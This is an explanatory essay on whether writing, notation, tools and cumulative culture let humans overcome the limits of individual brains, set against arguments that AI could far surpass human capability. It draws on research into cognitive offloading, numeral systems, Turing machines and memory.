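# Whether culture, writing and tools already let humans escape individual brain limits

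## The argument from brain limits and the objection from culture

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts and sends signals at about the speed of a car on a motorway. Some researchers infer from limits like these that artificial minds, which run on very different hardware, could come to far outperform people. The *headroom* of an artificial mind is how far it could exceed human performance before reaching its own limits.

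The *cultural objection* holds that human capability comes mainly from culture and tools, so limits on individual brains are a poor guide to how far AI could surpass us. People work with writing, mathematics, libraries, software and colleagues, and they learned most of what they can do from other people.

### What limits a brain

Physical limits make it hard to increase a brain's power by making it bigger. Douglas Fox, in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons. It makes up 2 percent of body weight and burns 20 percent of the calories a person uses at rest. In bigger brains the neurons sit further apart, so the axons (the fibres that carry their signals) have to be longer. *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences* notes that signal speed rises only with the square root of an axon's diameter. Doubling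 the diameter therefore multiplies the speed by about 1.4 but, according to Fox, doubles the energy use. Shrinking the parts doesn't help much either, because axons in the human cortex are already close to the size at which they stop being reliable. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons of about 150 to 200 nanometres become far too noisy, because the accidental opening of a single ion channel can set off a false signal.

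The brain's wiring is another possible limit. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, compared monkeys, apes and humans and found that grey matter, which holds the local circuits, grows almost in proportion to brain volume. White matter, which carries the long-distance connections, grows as volume to the power of 1.24. It fills about 35 percent of a human brain and would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. Hofman argues that processing capacity peaks at around 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present human size, and that brains larger than this would become less efficient. This is an extrapolation, since no primate has a brain nearly that large, but *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* describes the same underlying trade-off, in which connectivity between neurons falls quickly as brains grow and restoring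 it takes energy.

The brain limit people are most likely to notice when they think is *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and manipulate at one time. It seems to depend partly on how the brain is wired. Fox describes a 2009 study of 29 healthy people by Edward Bullmore and his collaborators, in which those with the most direct and fastest communication between brain areas had the best working memory. This is a correlation in a small group, so it is weak evidence by itself.

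Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, took the step from these limits to headroom in a podcast episode, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He set the brain beside a data centre:

| | Brain | Data centre | Ratio (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | 1 million |
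| Signal frequency | 100 to 200 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 50 to 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

Legg said that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit of what is possible. His figure for the speed of signals in the brain may be too high. Surgeons' recordings in *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus* gave an estimate of about 13 metres per second between areas of the cortex, though the data were so scattered that distance explained under 5 percent of the variation in delay. The two figures differ by a factor of about two, which hardly matters against the factor of ten million in his comparison.

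The ratios in the table compare hardware and don't show how much better a mind with ten million times the power would think. Legg considers it an open question whether computational complexity will keep some abilities close to the human level. A separate argument, from evolution, does not depend on hardware. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thought that we filled the niche because we got there first, which doesn't mean we are well adapted to it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Legg among its authors, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems are counted as well as single ones.

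### The objection from culture

The AI researcher François Chollet made this objection in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Chollet calls an individual human "pretty much useless on its own", in a passage that Flo Crivello quotes at length in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. He argues that civilisation, the knowledge and external systems people have built up over thousands of years, lifts humans above other apes. In his account, a scientist who makes a breakthrough hands over large parts of the problem to computers, colleagues, paper notes and mathematical notation, and the scientist's own thinking may matter no more to the whole process than one transistor does to a chip.

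Most of the things on that list are *cognitive technologies*, meaning anything people make that changes how they think or remember, such as writing, numerals, diagrams, calculators and computers. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang uses the phrase in his essay *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*. He treats computers as the latest cognitive technology, but says they speed up innovation only when many people use them.

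Chollet also argues that people are held back by their circumstances rather than their brains. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken a single language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few problems that needed such talent. He thinks circumstances have improved a little since then but are still the bottleneck, so an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart contemporary person. He also thinks that future AIs could not build AIs greater than themselves, just as no individual human could. AI would instead join civilisation's long-running process of self-improvement, which he believes proceeds at a linear pace. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes nearly all of this, passage by passage, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

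Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that people who changed history rarely did it by intelligence alone, but disagrees that progress is "linear". He argues that it accelerates because advances in one field help another. Quantum physics helps engineers build computers, for example, and computer simulations help physicists. Barak adds that a larger, faster-running simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery. This is a problem for the cultural objection, because Barak accepts that culture drives progress and still expects a large gain from extra minds.

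The philosopher Neil Levy published a more guarded version of the objection, *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016), a year before Chollet. Levy accepts the argument from brain limits as far as intelligence goes. He thinks limits on processing speed and conscious thought seem to be accidents of our biology, which enough fast processors could overcome. But he doubts whether more intelligence brings more power to solve problems and shape the world, because he thinks intelligence is not what gave humans that power.

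His best evidence comes from the deaths of explorers. In 1846 two British ships under Sir John Franklin became trapped in ice at King William Island, which the local Netsilik Inuit considered rich in resources. The crews were well equipped and Franklin was on his fourth Arctic trip, but they all died. Half a century later, Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island and survived because the Netsilik taught him how. In Australia in 1861, members of the Burke and Wills expedition copied the Aboriginal method of making cakes from nardoo seeds but skipped the roasting. The cakes filled their stomachs but depleted their vitamin B and probably hastened their deaths. Both expeditions lacked the local *cumulative culture*, meaning knowledge and techniques that people have improved over generations until no individual could have invented them alone.

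The stories are good evidence that human-level intelligence cannot quickly replace generations of trial and error. They are much weaker evidence about minds well above the human level, because everyone on the ships had human-level intelligence. Levy grants that machines might dominate us through intelligence even if we never dominated anything that way ourselves, but he gives two reasons for doubt. First, any mind may need some of the shortcuts humans use, because almost anything can bear on almost anything else and no amount of processing power lets a thinker check it all. Second, some apparent defects are useful in groups. Confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that favours one's own view, makes people reason poorly alone, but when people with different views argue together, it gives every view a determined attacker and a determined defender. Removing the bias from an AI might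 therefore remove something useful.

Levy concedes, however, that he sees no obstacle in principle to AIs acquiring culture of their own, and that greater intelligence would give them the advantage "given equality of cumulative culture". This was speculation in 2016, but developers have since trained AI models on almost all sources of written text, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, so AIs now share at least the written part of the human inheritance. That does not cover unwritten knowledge, such as what Amundsen had to be shown. Levy also thinks AIs might improve the way culture accumulates, for instance by testing variants of a practice in simulation.

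Levy remains an optimist for a different reason. Groups deliberate better when their members hold genuinely different opinions and assumptions, so AIs would have reason to value human diversity and to keep people well enough to go on inquiring. AIs could try to simulate that diversity, but drawing on actual humans might take fewer resources. People, meanwhile, could adopt the AIs' innovations. Levy acknowledges that this argument isn't decisive, because the simulation might work well enough or AIs might outpace us culturally as well. The argument also concerns what AIs would want, not how far they could surpass us. It weakens as the gap widens, since Levy thinks human culture will be worth more to AIs if we don't fall too far behind.

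### Three claims that need separating

Chollet and Levy both begin with what made humans successful and end with what AI will be able to do. Getting from one to the other takes more than one claim:

- The explanatory claim: culture accounts for most human achievement.
- The compensatory claim: tools remove the limits of the brain.
- The comparative claim: AI therefore gains little over an *aided human*, a person working with the books, notation, software and colleagues normally available to them.

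Several recent papers support the explanatory claim. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributes the cognitive explosion of the last 50,000 years to the accumulation of tools rather than to any improvement in neural hardware. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that a significant part of human intelligence lies in knowledge passed between generations through language, institutions and artefacts. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) object on similar grounds to measuring AI against individual intelligence.

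Even if all of them are right, the comparative claim doesn't follow, as a toy calculation shows. Let *B* stand for the power of a brain, *C* for the culture available to it and *P* for performance, and let *P* = *B* × *C*. Over 50,000 years, *B* stays at 1 while *C* climbs from 1 to 1,000, so performance rises a thousandfold entirely through culture. A mind with *B* = 10 and the same culture would score 10,000, ten times as much as the aided human. If instead *P* = *B* + *C*, the same history takes performance from 2 to 1,001, again entirely through culture, but the mind with *B* = 10 reaches only 1,010, a gain of less than 1 percent. Real thinking follows neither formula. But brains have barely varied over the period, so the historical record cannot show what a much better brain would do with the same culture. That depends on whether tools multiply brain power or substitute for it, and only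 the compensatory claim implies an answer.

Crivello accepts the explanatory claim but rejects the comparative one. He roughly estimates that 99 percent of a person's ability to control their environment depends on the century they were born in and less than 1 percent on their IQ. But he still thinks brains are the bottleneck in advancing the frontier of knowledge.

Chollet supplied the missing step in posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith reproduces in his newsletter Noahpinion. Chollet grants that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but says "these are mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". If that is true, the table of hardware ratios does little to support the argument from brain limits. Smith doubts it, because people working together can share only the patterns that one of them can grasp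 and put into words.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a blog post answering Chollet, Alex Towell imagines someone who writes down 500 variables in a notebook. The writer can look up any of them exactly, but can still think about how they relate only a few at a time, and so misses any pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together. Towell probably makes too much of this, since a person with a computer can run a statistical model over all 500 at once. But that requires a computer, because a notebook only helps with storage. The claim that tools compensate for brain limits therefore treats "tools" too broadly. "Unlimited working memory" and "perfect recall" are separate advantages that may need separate remedies.

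AI's advantage could also be small for reasons unrelated to culture. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because so much of the outcome is chance and good human forecasters are already near the limit. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that some work needs many people together with AI, sensors and measuring instruments, and that no AI could do it alone. That may well be true, but no human could do it alone either, and the argument doesn't settle how much the AI contributes.

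Any comparison with aided humans must also specify in advance which tools they have. Genewein and colleagues point out that human performance improves with technology, and that without some cut-off people could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one and then asking it. They define superintelligence as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. Setting the bar that high already concedes the explanatory claim, so the cultural objection depends on the compensatory one. Testing that claim means examining the aids one at a time, from the written page to the research institution, to see which limits each relieves and which it leaves in place.

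## How writing and notation extend what one brain can work out

Pencil and paper give a person *external memory*, information kept outside the brain and consulted when needed. They also let a person find facts by looking at the page instead of searching memory, and a good notation turns a hard operation into a few simple rules.

### Holding intermediate results

The school method for 347 × 286 multiplies 347 by each digit of 286 in turn and then adds the three rows.

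| Row | Digit products | Carries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 347 × 6 | 42, 24, 18 | 4, 2 | 2,082 |
| 347 × 80 | 56, 32, 24 | 5, 3 | 27,760 |
| 347 × 200 | 14, 8, 6 | 1 | 69,400 |
| Adding the rows | none | 1, 1, 1 | 99,242 |

The whole calculation takes nine digit products and eight carries. (The last product in each row needs no carry. In the first row, 18 plus the carried 2 makes 20, and both digits go straight onto the page.)

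Someone multiplying on paper can forget each result as soon as they have written it down. They have to keep at most three digits in mind at once, for example the carried 5 and the product 32 when they multiply 4 by 8 in the second row. If they write the carries in small figures above the line, they need to keep only two in mind.

Suppose someone hears the question and uses the same method in their head, starting with the hundreds and keeping a running total. They still need nine single-digit multiplications and eight carries. But when they reach 4 × 8, they are holding seven numbers: 347, which they will need again; the 8 and the 6 from 286; the running total of 694 hundreds; the 6 they found for the new row; the carried 5; and the product 32. These total twelve digits, not counting the zeros or the person's place in the procedure. If they can see the question throughout, they hold at most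 nine digits at once, near the end.

Most people can't keep twelve digits in working memory while also doing arithmetic, so many who find this calculation routine with a pencil can't do it without one. Paper doesn't shorten the arithmetic, however, and it can't help someone who doesn't know 4 times 8.

A good mental calculator might avoid most of the memory load of multiplying 286 by 347. Since 286 × 7 is 2,002, 286 × 350 is 100,100, and subtracting 3 × 286 (858) leaves 99,242. But a person has to notice this shortcut, and having paper doesn't help much with that.

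### Letting the eye do the searching

A diagram can contain the same information as a text and still be much easier to use. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) distinguishes two ways in which a diagram and a text can be equivalent. They are *informationally equivalent* if a person could work out everything in either one from the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other.

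Larkin and Simon's first example is a mechanics problem with three pulleys, two weights and several ropes, in which the solver has to find the ratio of the weights. They wrote the facts as a list of sentences and applied four rules of physics to them. The solution takes seven steps and gives a ratio of 5 to 1. But at every step the solver has to search the list for the relevant facts, which takes 138 checks in total. The last step needs 31, partly because the solver must check that no other rope supports the second weight.

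They then indexed the same facts by location, as a sketch does. The next fact the solver needed was always at its current location or a neighbouring one, and there were at most two neighbours to check. The solver still needed seven steps, but it had almost no searching to do.

In a geometry problem about two lines crossing a pair of parallels, drawing the figure mainly saved the work of recognising its elements. The solver must prove that two triangles are congruent without being told which two. A computer program that started from 15 given elements had to add 78 more, such as points, segments and angles, before it could apply any geometry, which then added only 10. Anyone who draws the figure sees most of those 78 elements at once.

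These numbers describe models, and Larkin and Simon did not time people solving the problems. They also assumed that the eye supplies such elements at "essentially zero cost", so part of the result follows from that assumption. Still, everyone they watched try the pulley problem began by drawing a sketch, which fits their explanation.

Diagrams don't always help. The reader needs rules for drawing conclusions from a diagram, and Larkin and Simon suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may lack those rules. They also point out that although a diagram can put related information together, nothing guarantees that a particular one does, or that what it makes easy to see is useful.

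Diagrams show that a notebook can do more than store things, which weakens Alex Towell's example of the writer with 500 variables. Plotting two columns of numbers on a graph can reveal at a glance a curve or a sudden jump that is hard to notice in the columns. But a page has only two dimensions. Plotting every pair of 500 variables would take 124,750 graphs, and a pattern that depends on many variables together might not show up in any of them.

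### Numerals that simplify arithmetic

The school method also depends on the way we write numbers. Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, broke the multiplication of two terms into five steps. For 40 × 80 they are:

1. Find the power of ten in each number (1 and 1).
2. Add the powers (2).
3. Find the digit values (4 and 8).
4. Multiply them (32).
5. Attach the power to the product (3,200).

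Hindu-Arabic numerals, now used almost everywhere, show a digit's power of ten by its position. Someone multiplying two numbers can therefore work out the powers by looking at the page, and needs to remember only the values of the digits and the multiplication table. The ancient Greeks wrote numbers with letters, such as delta for 4, mu for 40 and pi for 80. Each letter gave both the digit and the power, and nothing in the shape of mu shows that it is ten times delta, so a reader had to separate the two mentally. Zhang and Norman count five steps in multiplication, of which Hindu-Arabic numerals move three onto the page, while Greek numerals leave all five in the head.

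This count comes from analysing the task and does not measure how much faster people calculate. Zhang and Norman (1995), in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems*, used multiplication again to argue that complex work with numbers interweaves information in the head with information on the page. Their earlier paper also notes that a larger base makes numbers shorter but gives people bigger addition and multiplication tables to memorise.

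Roman numerals are the usual example of a bad notation. Written out in full, 347 is CCCXXXXVII and 286 is CCLXXXVI. Multiplying every symbol in one by every symbol in the other takes 80 products, against nine with our digits. Each product is easy (X times L is D), but there are many to keep track of. Still, Lengnink and Schlimm (2010), in *Learning and understanding numeral systems*, cite earlier work by Schlimm and Neth showing that the Roman system has no limitations in principle for basic arithmetic.

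The comparison is also a little unfair, because people who used Roman numerals did not calculate with them. According to World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math*, they moved counters on a board marked with lines for ones, tens, hundreds and so on, and wrote down only the result. The board also used place value, and the methods for multiplication and long division were much like modern ones. So Roman merchants and clerks already had much of the convenience of our numerals, but in a separate device.

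Hindu-Arabic numerals provided a single set of marks for both the working and the answer. Moving a counter erases the previous stage of a calculation, while a written calculation stays on the page, where someone else can check it. Hindu-Arabic numerals replaced Roman numerals in Europe between about 1200 and 1500, but Lengnink and Schlimm describe the reasons as still largely unknown, so this advantage can't be assumed to explain the change. The anthropologist Stephen Chrisomalis objects more generally to treating our numerals as the final stage of an evolution.

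### Actions that save thinking

*Cognitive offloading* is the use of an action or an external aid to reduce the mental work a task requires. It doesn't have to involve symbols. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, looked for it in Tetris, a video game in which players turn and shift falling shapes to fill complete rows. They chose the game because it is fast. If players waste no time, every keystroke should move the shape towards its final position.

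Many keystrokes in Tetris don't bring the player closer to the goal. A shape with four orientations should need 1.5 turns on average, because it appears in a random orientation and may need any of the four. Players turned such shapes more often than that, and sometimes began before they could have decided where to put them. Kirsh and Maglio call these extra moves *epistemic actions*, meaning physical actions whose main purpose is to make thinking quicker, more reliable or less demanding on memory. They call moves that do bring the player closer to the goal *pragmatic actions*.

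Speed is the most obvious reason to turn a shape on the screen instead of in the head. A player can press a button to turn it 90 degrees in as little as 100 milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio estimated, from a pilot test with only three players, that imagining the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. Even if choosing the button takes another 200 milliseconds, turning the shape on the screen is still much faster.

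In their clearest example, which is rarer, players moved the shape all the way to a side wall and back before dropping it. This doesn't advance the goal directly, but it lets a player count columns from the wall and check that the shape is in the right one. Players did it in about 1 percent of drops, mostly long ones, where a misjudgment is more likely. Experts usually dropped shapes from about 16 squares up, but from about 20 after moving them to the wall and back.

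Researchers disagree about whether better players do more of this. Kirsh and Maglio later argued that they do, but Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, found the opposite in 173 games by 59 tournament players, whose qualifying scores ran from 867 to 236,305. The best players used these actions less under all five definitions the study applied, although under the loosest definitions, use rose with skill among weaker players before falling. Destefano and colleagues also warn that many apparent epistemic actions are slips or changes of plan. A player who moves a shape to the wall and back, for example, may have seen a better place for it.

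The later study had far more players and a much wider range of skill, so its finding about experts is probably the better guide. The finding makes sense if people offload mental work when doing so takes less effort than thinking it through. Practice speeds up the mental work until the extra keystrokes are no longer worth making. Offloading can therefore help people while they learn a skill but play little part once they have mastered it.

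### What a person with enough paper could compute

In 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, Alan Turing addressed how far a person could in principle get by calculating with pencil and paper. He reduced the procedure to a very simple machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares. At each step the machine reads one square, and a rule determines what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next.

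Turing justified giving his machine a finite number of internal states by the limits of human memory. *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* points out that this looks odd, because the tape seems to be the machine's memory and is the only part without a limit. The justification makes sense if the tape stands for the paper a person writes on and the internal states stand for the person's mind. Turing also noted that nobody can tell at a glance whether two very long theorem numbers are the same, and that a person would have to compare them figure by figure, perhaps ticking off each one in pencil.

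Without the tape, a machine with a fixed number of states cannot multiply numbers of every length, because long enough numbers will exceed what it can store. With a tape that can grow, a single well-chosen machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, a property called *universality*. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* explains Turing's argument that his scheme covers anything a human being could do by following a definite method. The machine still cannot solve some problems, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop, but ordinary computers cannot solve them either.

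A patient person with enough paper could carry out any computation that an AI running on a digital computer can, because they could follow the AI's program by hand. This is the strongest theoretical support for the cultural objection.

The physicist David Deutsch goes further and concludes that humans can understand anything that can be explained. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in the blog post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, he rejects the astrophysicist Martin Rees's speculation that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I," and argues that if our brains lack only speed and memory, people can make up the difference with computers, as they did for centuries with pencil and paper.

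A reader commenting on the same post objects that only a machine with infinite memory and unlimited programmability is truly universal, and people have neither. We cannot wipe and reload our brains, so built-in ways of thinking might constrain us for good. The reader adds that AIs are also finite, though their limits may be less restrictive. The point about memory isn't very strong, because a person can always fetch more paper. The point about programmability is stronger, but someone with quite rigid habits of thought could still carry out Turing's steps one by one.

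Deutsch's argument is weakest at the step from computing to understanding. A person who works through a strong chess program by hand will eventually write down an excellent move, but may have no idea why it is good. The person and the paper have done the computation together, yet the reason for the move may be spread over millions of lines of play that nobody could survey. Turing's result shows only that the person can compute the move. To show that they could also understand it, Deutsch needs a separate argument that any explanation can be broken into pieces a human can grasp and put back together.

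Deutsch's argument also requires human brains to be alike in the relevant way, since otherwise some people might be universal and others not. Asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast about people who struggle with tasks such as reading a driver's licence, he answered that if this is 24 percent of the population, the cause is "definitely not hardware" but software, meaning roughly what a person has learned. He therefore expects that learning could close the gap, except in cases of brain damage. But how common a difficulty is doesn't settle its cause, and Deutsch grants in the same answer that we don't yet know enough about the brain.

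### How long it would take

Universality also puts no limit on how long a computation takes. A person who carries out one elementary step per second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, completes 7.2 million steps a year. A computer that does a billion such steps per second does more in one second than this person would in 138 years.

Deutsch saw part of this difficulty in an earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality*, where he reserved the word "universality" for machines that don't need impracticably large resources. Computer scientists usually call a computation impractical if the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A person with a pencil can pass that test and still be too slow to be useful, because a slowdown by a fixed factor of a billion isn't exponential growth.

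The calculation of pi shows what this means for real people. William Shanks, who ran a boarding school in the north of England, published pi to 607 decimal places in 1853 and to 707 in 1873. He used a formula that John Machin had found in 1706:

π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239)

To find each arctangent, Shanks had to add and subtract the terms of a series:

arctan(*x*) = *x* − *x*³/3 + *x*⁵/5 − …

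Each new term of the first series adds about 1.4 correct decimal places, and each new term of the second about 4.8. Reaching 707 places therefore takes roughly 500 terms of the first and 150 of the second, many of them hundreds of digits long. No one could do this in their head, but on paper it required only repeated division and addition.

Shanks made a mistake, so his value of pi is wrong from the 528th of its 707 decimal places onwards. Nobody noticed for more than 70 years, until D. F. Ferguson recalculated pi with a different formula in the mid-1940s. Writing the results down had preserved the wrong digits along with the correct ones. A written calculation can be checked, but someone has to take the time to do it, and checking one this long meant redoing much of the work.

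In September 1949 a team led by George Reitwiesner used ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate 2,037 decimal places of pi in about 70 hours. They used Machin's formula, as Shanks had, so the advantage didn't come from better mathematics. The work grows roughly with the square of the number of places, because more places require both more terms and longer ones, so ENIAC's calculation took about eight times as much work as Shanks's 707 places.

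In principle Shanks could also have reached 2,037 places, only more slowly, but a difference in speed this large determines which calculations anyone attempts. ENIAC was itself a human tool, used by Reitwiesner's team, which supports Deutsch's point about computers but doesn't show the same for pencils. Writing meant that Shanks didn't have to remember the digits, but only a machine that did the steps for him could have overcome his slowness.

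Standard theory isn't much use for measuring such differences, because it mostly describes how the number of steps and amount of memory a method needs grow as problems become very large. People solve small problems, where it matters whether a method takes 20 steps or 200. The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Santosh Vempala (2020) built a model for this purpose in *The complexity of human computation via a concrete model with an application to passwords*. The person in the model has a very small short-term memory and a large long-term memory that is quick to read but slow to write to. The effort a method takes depends on how much the person must memorise beforehand, how many mental steps each use takes, and how much they must hold in mind along the way.

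Blum and Vempala mainly apply their work to passwords. Someone memorises a secret rule once, such as a random digit for each letter of the alphabet, and then uses a short chain of small additions to turn any website's name into a password. The method has to be easy enough to do in one's head, but secure enough that an attacker who has seen some of the passwords, and whose computer can take 10²⁴ steps, cannot work out the next one. Blum and Vempala give a specific number of steps because the usual distinction between polynomial and exponential growth is not very informative for inputs as short as a website's name.

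The model describes people without paper, but its way of counting also shows what paper changes. For 347 × 286, writing down the work cuts the peak memory load from twelve digits to three but leaves the nine products and eight carries unchanged. The memory saving grows with longer calculations, because paper can hold any number of digits. The number of steps also grows, and a person still has to do them one at a time.

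## What external aids leave unchanged in memory and attention

Doing long multiplication on paper reduces how much a person has to remember, but it doesn't enlarge their memory. Risko and Gilbert, in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), reviewed the early experiments on such aids and asked why people use them and how they affect thinking. Research since then suggests that aids store information very well, though people tend to remember less of what they store. Aids do much less to increase how much people can hold in mind at once or how fast they can take in information.

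### How much a reminder helps

Diary studies suggest that 50 to 70 percent of everyday memory failures involve forgetting to do something, rather than forgetting a fact or a name. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple way to study this. Participants see ten numbered circles in a box and have to drag them to the bottom in order, but are told at the start that circle 3, for example, should go to the top instead. They may forget this by the time they reach circle 3, so they can move it close to the top edge straight away as a reminder, much as someone might leave a parcel by the front door.

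In a harder version, with several of these instructions at once, people typically get 50 to 60 percent right from memory and 90 to 100 percent right with reminders. Going from 55 to 95 percent means making one-ninth as many mistakes. Gilbert (2014), in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, ran four online experiments with 1,196 people in total and found that performance on this brief task weakly predicted whether participants remembered a real errand up to a week later.

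People don't seem reluctant to use reminders. In one version of the task, they earn 10 points for each item they remember unaided and fewer for each item they remember with a reminder. Someone who remembers 55 percent of items unaided averages 5.5 points per item, so they would score higher with perfect reminders if each reminded item earned 6 points, but lower if it earned 5. Gilbert and colleagues report that participants consistently choose reminders more often than they should to maximize their points.

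Reminders and notes also reduce the differences between people's memory scores, according to *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (Burnett and Richmond, 2026), which combined the results of earlier experiments. If these aids multiplied brain power, people with good memories would gain the most and the differences would grow. Part of the reduction may arise because people with reminders often score close to 100 percent, which leaves little room for differences. Still, for remembering a list or an errand, the aid seems to substitute for the brain, as the compensatory claim requires.

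### When the aid disappears

Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, tested what happens when an expected reminder doesn't appear. They asked 320 students to judge whether strings of letters were real words. The students had also studied four word pairs, such as DUNE and MANOR. If DUNE appeared, they had to press the space bar and type MANOR.

In a first session, students who expected reminders always got them. Before the second, the researchers told some of these students that reminders were certain and others that the chance was 50 percent, then withheld them from about half of each group. Among students who had been told a reminder was certain, those who got one responded correctly 76 percent of the time, and those who didn't responded correctly 15 percent of the time. Students in the same part of the study who never expected a reminder scored 29 percent.

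So losing a trusted reminder may be worse than never having had one, but the evidence for this is weak. Each student had only four chances to respond in the second session, and the data are less than three times as likely if the shortfall is real as if it isn't. The experiment gives better evidence about what people think about while they wait. When interrupted and asked what was on their minds, students who were certain of a reminder mentioned the word pairs about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for those who expected none. Students who expected a 50 percent chance of a reminder were in between. Trusting the aid had freed students' attention for the main task, but probably left them less prepared to do without it.

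A review of research on lists and notes, *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information*, similarly reports that people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who rely on memory throughout.

This could mean that using an aid harms memory, or just that people don't bother to learn what they can look up. Three experiments in *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) point to the second explanation. In the first, 172 students copied arrangements of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another. They could see only one window at a time, so they could either memorise many pictures at each look or look back often. For half of them, the window with the original took two seconds to open.

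The students who had to wait looked at the original 2.3 times per arrangement on average, against 3.6 for the students who could look freely. They also took longer, 55 seconds against 49, even without counting the waits. But in a surprise test afterwards they put 7.1 of the 12 pictures in the right place, against 5.9 for the others.

In the second experiment, students who knew a test was coming looked back less and remembered more. In the third, the researchers made some students offload as much as possible, and those who knew about the test almost completely made up for the harm to their memory. People can therefore still learn while using an aid, but they have to make a deliberate effort.

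### The Google effect

In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments on the *Google effect*, the tendency to remember less of the information that people expect to find again on a computer. Participants typed trivia statements into a computer and later recalled fewer of those they thought it had saved than of those they thought it had erased. Columbia University's *Study Finds That Memory Works Differently in the Age of Google* describes another experiment, in which participants believed that the computer was saving each statement in one of five folders. They recalled the folder names better than the statements, though the comparison is a little uneven because there were only five names to learn.

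The best-known failed replications concern a different experiment from the same paper, although the effect itself has a reputation for failing to replicate. In that experiment, participants answered easy or hard trivia questions and then pressed a key to identify the colour of each word they were shown. After hard questions they were slower to respond to words such as "Google", and Sparrow and her collaborators concluded that hard questions make people think of the internet. Colin Camerer and colleagues didn't find this slowing in a larger replication in 2018. Sparrow objected that they had repeated the words, changed an accompanying memory task, and used computer terms chosen in 2006.

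Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions*, repeated the test with up-to-date words and a design closer to Sparrow's description. After hard questions, the 89 participants in the final analysis took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to other words, so the expected delay did not appear. The data were about five times more likely if the effect doesn't exist than if it does.

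The finding about memory has held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, reproduced it in two experiments, but only when a practice round had shown participants that the computer saved files reliably. This fits Dupre and Ball's result, since in both cases people stopped making the effort once they trusted the aid. The memory effect probably has little to do with Google. The British Psychological Society pointed out that the 2011 study didn't involve the internet, and that writing the statements in notebooks might have had the same effect.

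Saving something can also make it easier to learn something else. In *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, Stone and Storm gave 20 students pairs of ten-noun lists and 20 seconds to study each list. Students recalled 43 percent of the second list when they had saved the first before studying the second, and 33 percent when they had closed the first without saving it. The gain was 10 percentage points, or one word per list, but with so few students the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17 points.

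Runge and colleagues later replicated the benefit in *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021), and in one experiment they also found worse memory for the saved material. According to Storm and Stone's *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, the benefit disappears if people think the saving is unreliable, or if the first file is too small to interfere with the second. This suggests that the students gained no extra capacity and probably did better because they could stop trying to remember the first file.

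### A few chunks at a time

The psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Nelson Cowan, in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), argued that the real limit is about four *chunks* when people cannot rehearse the items or group them further. A chunk is a set of items remembered as a single unit. Most English speakers remember the letters FBI as one chunk but FXQ as three. The students in Grinschgl and colleagues' first experiment averaged just under four coloured squares and just under five locations on two tests of working memory, which is close to Cowan's figure.

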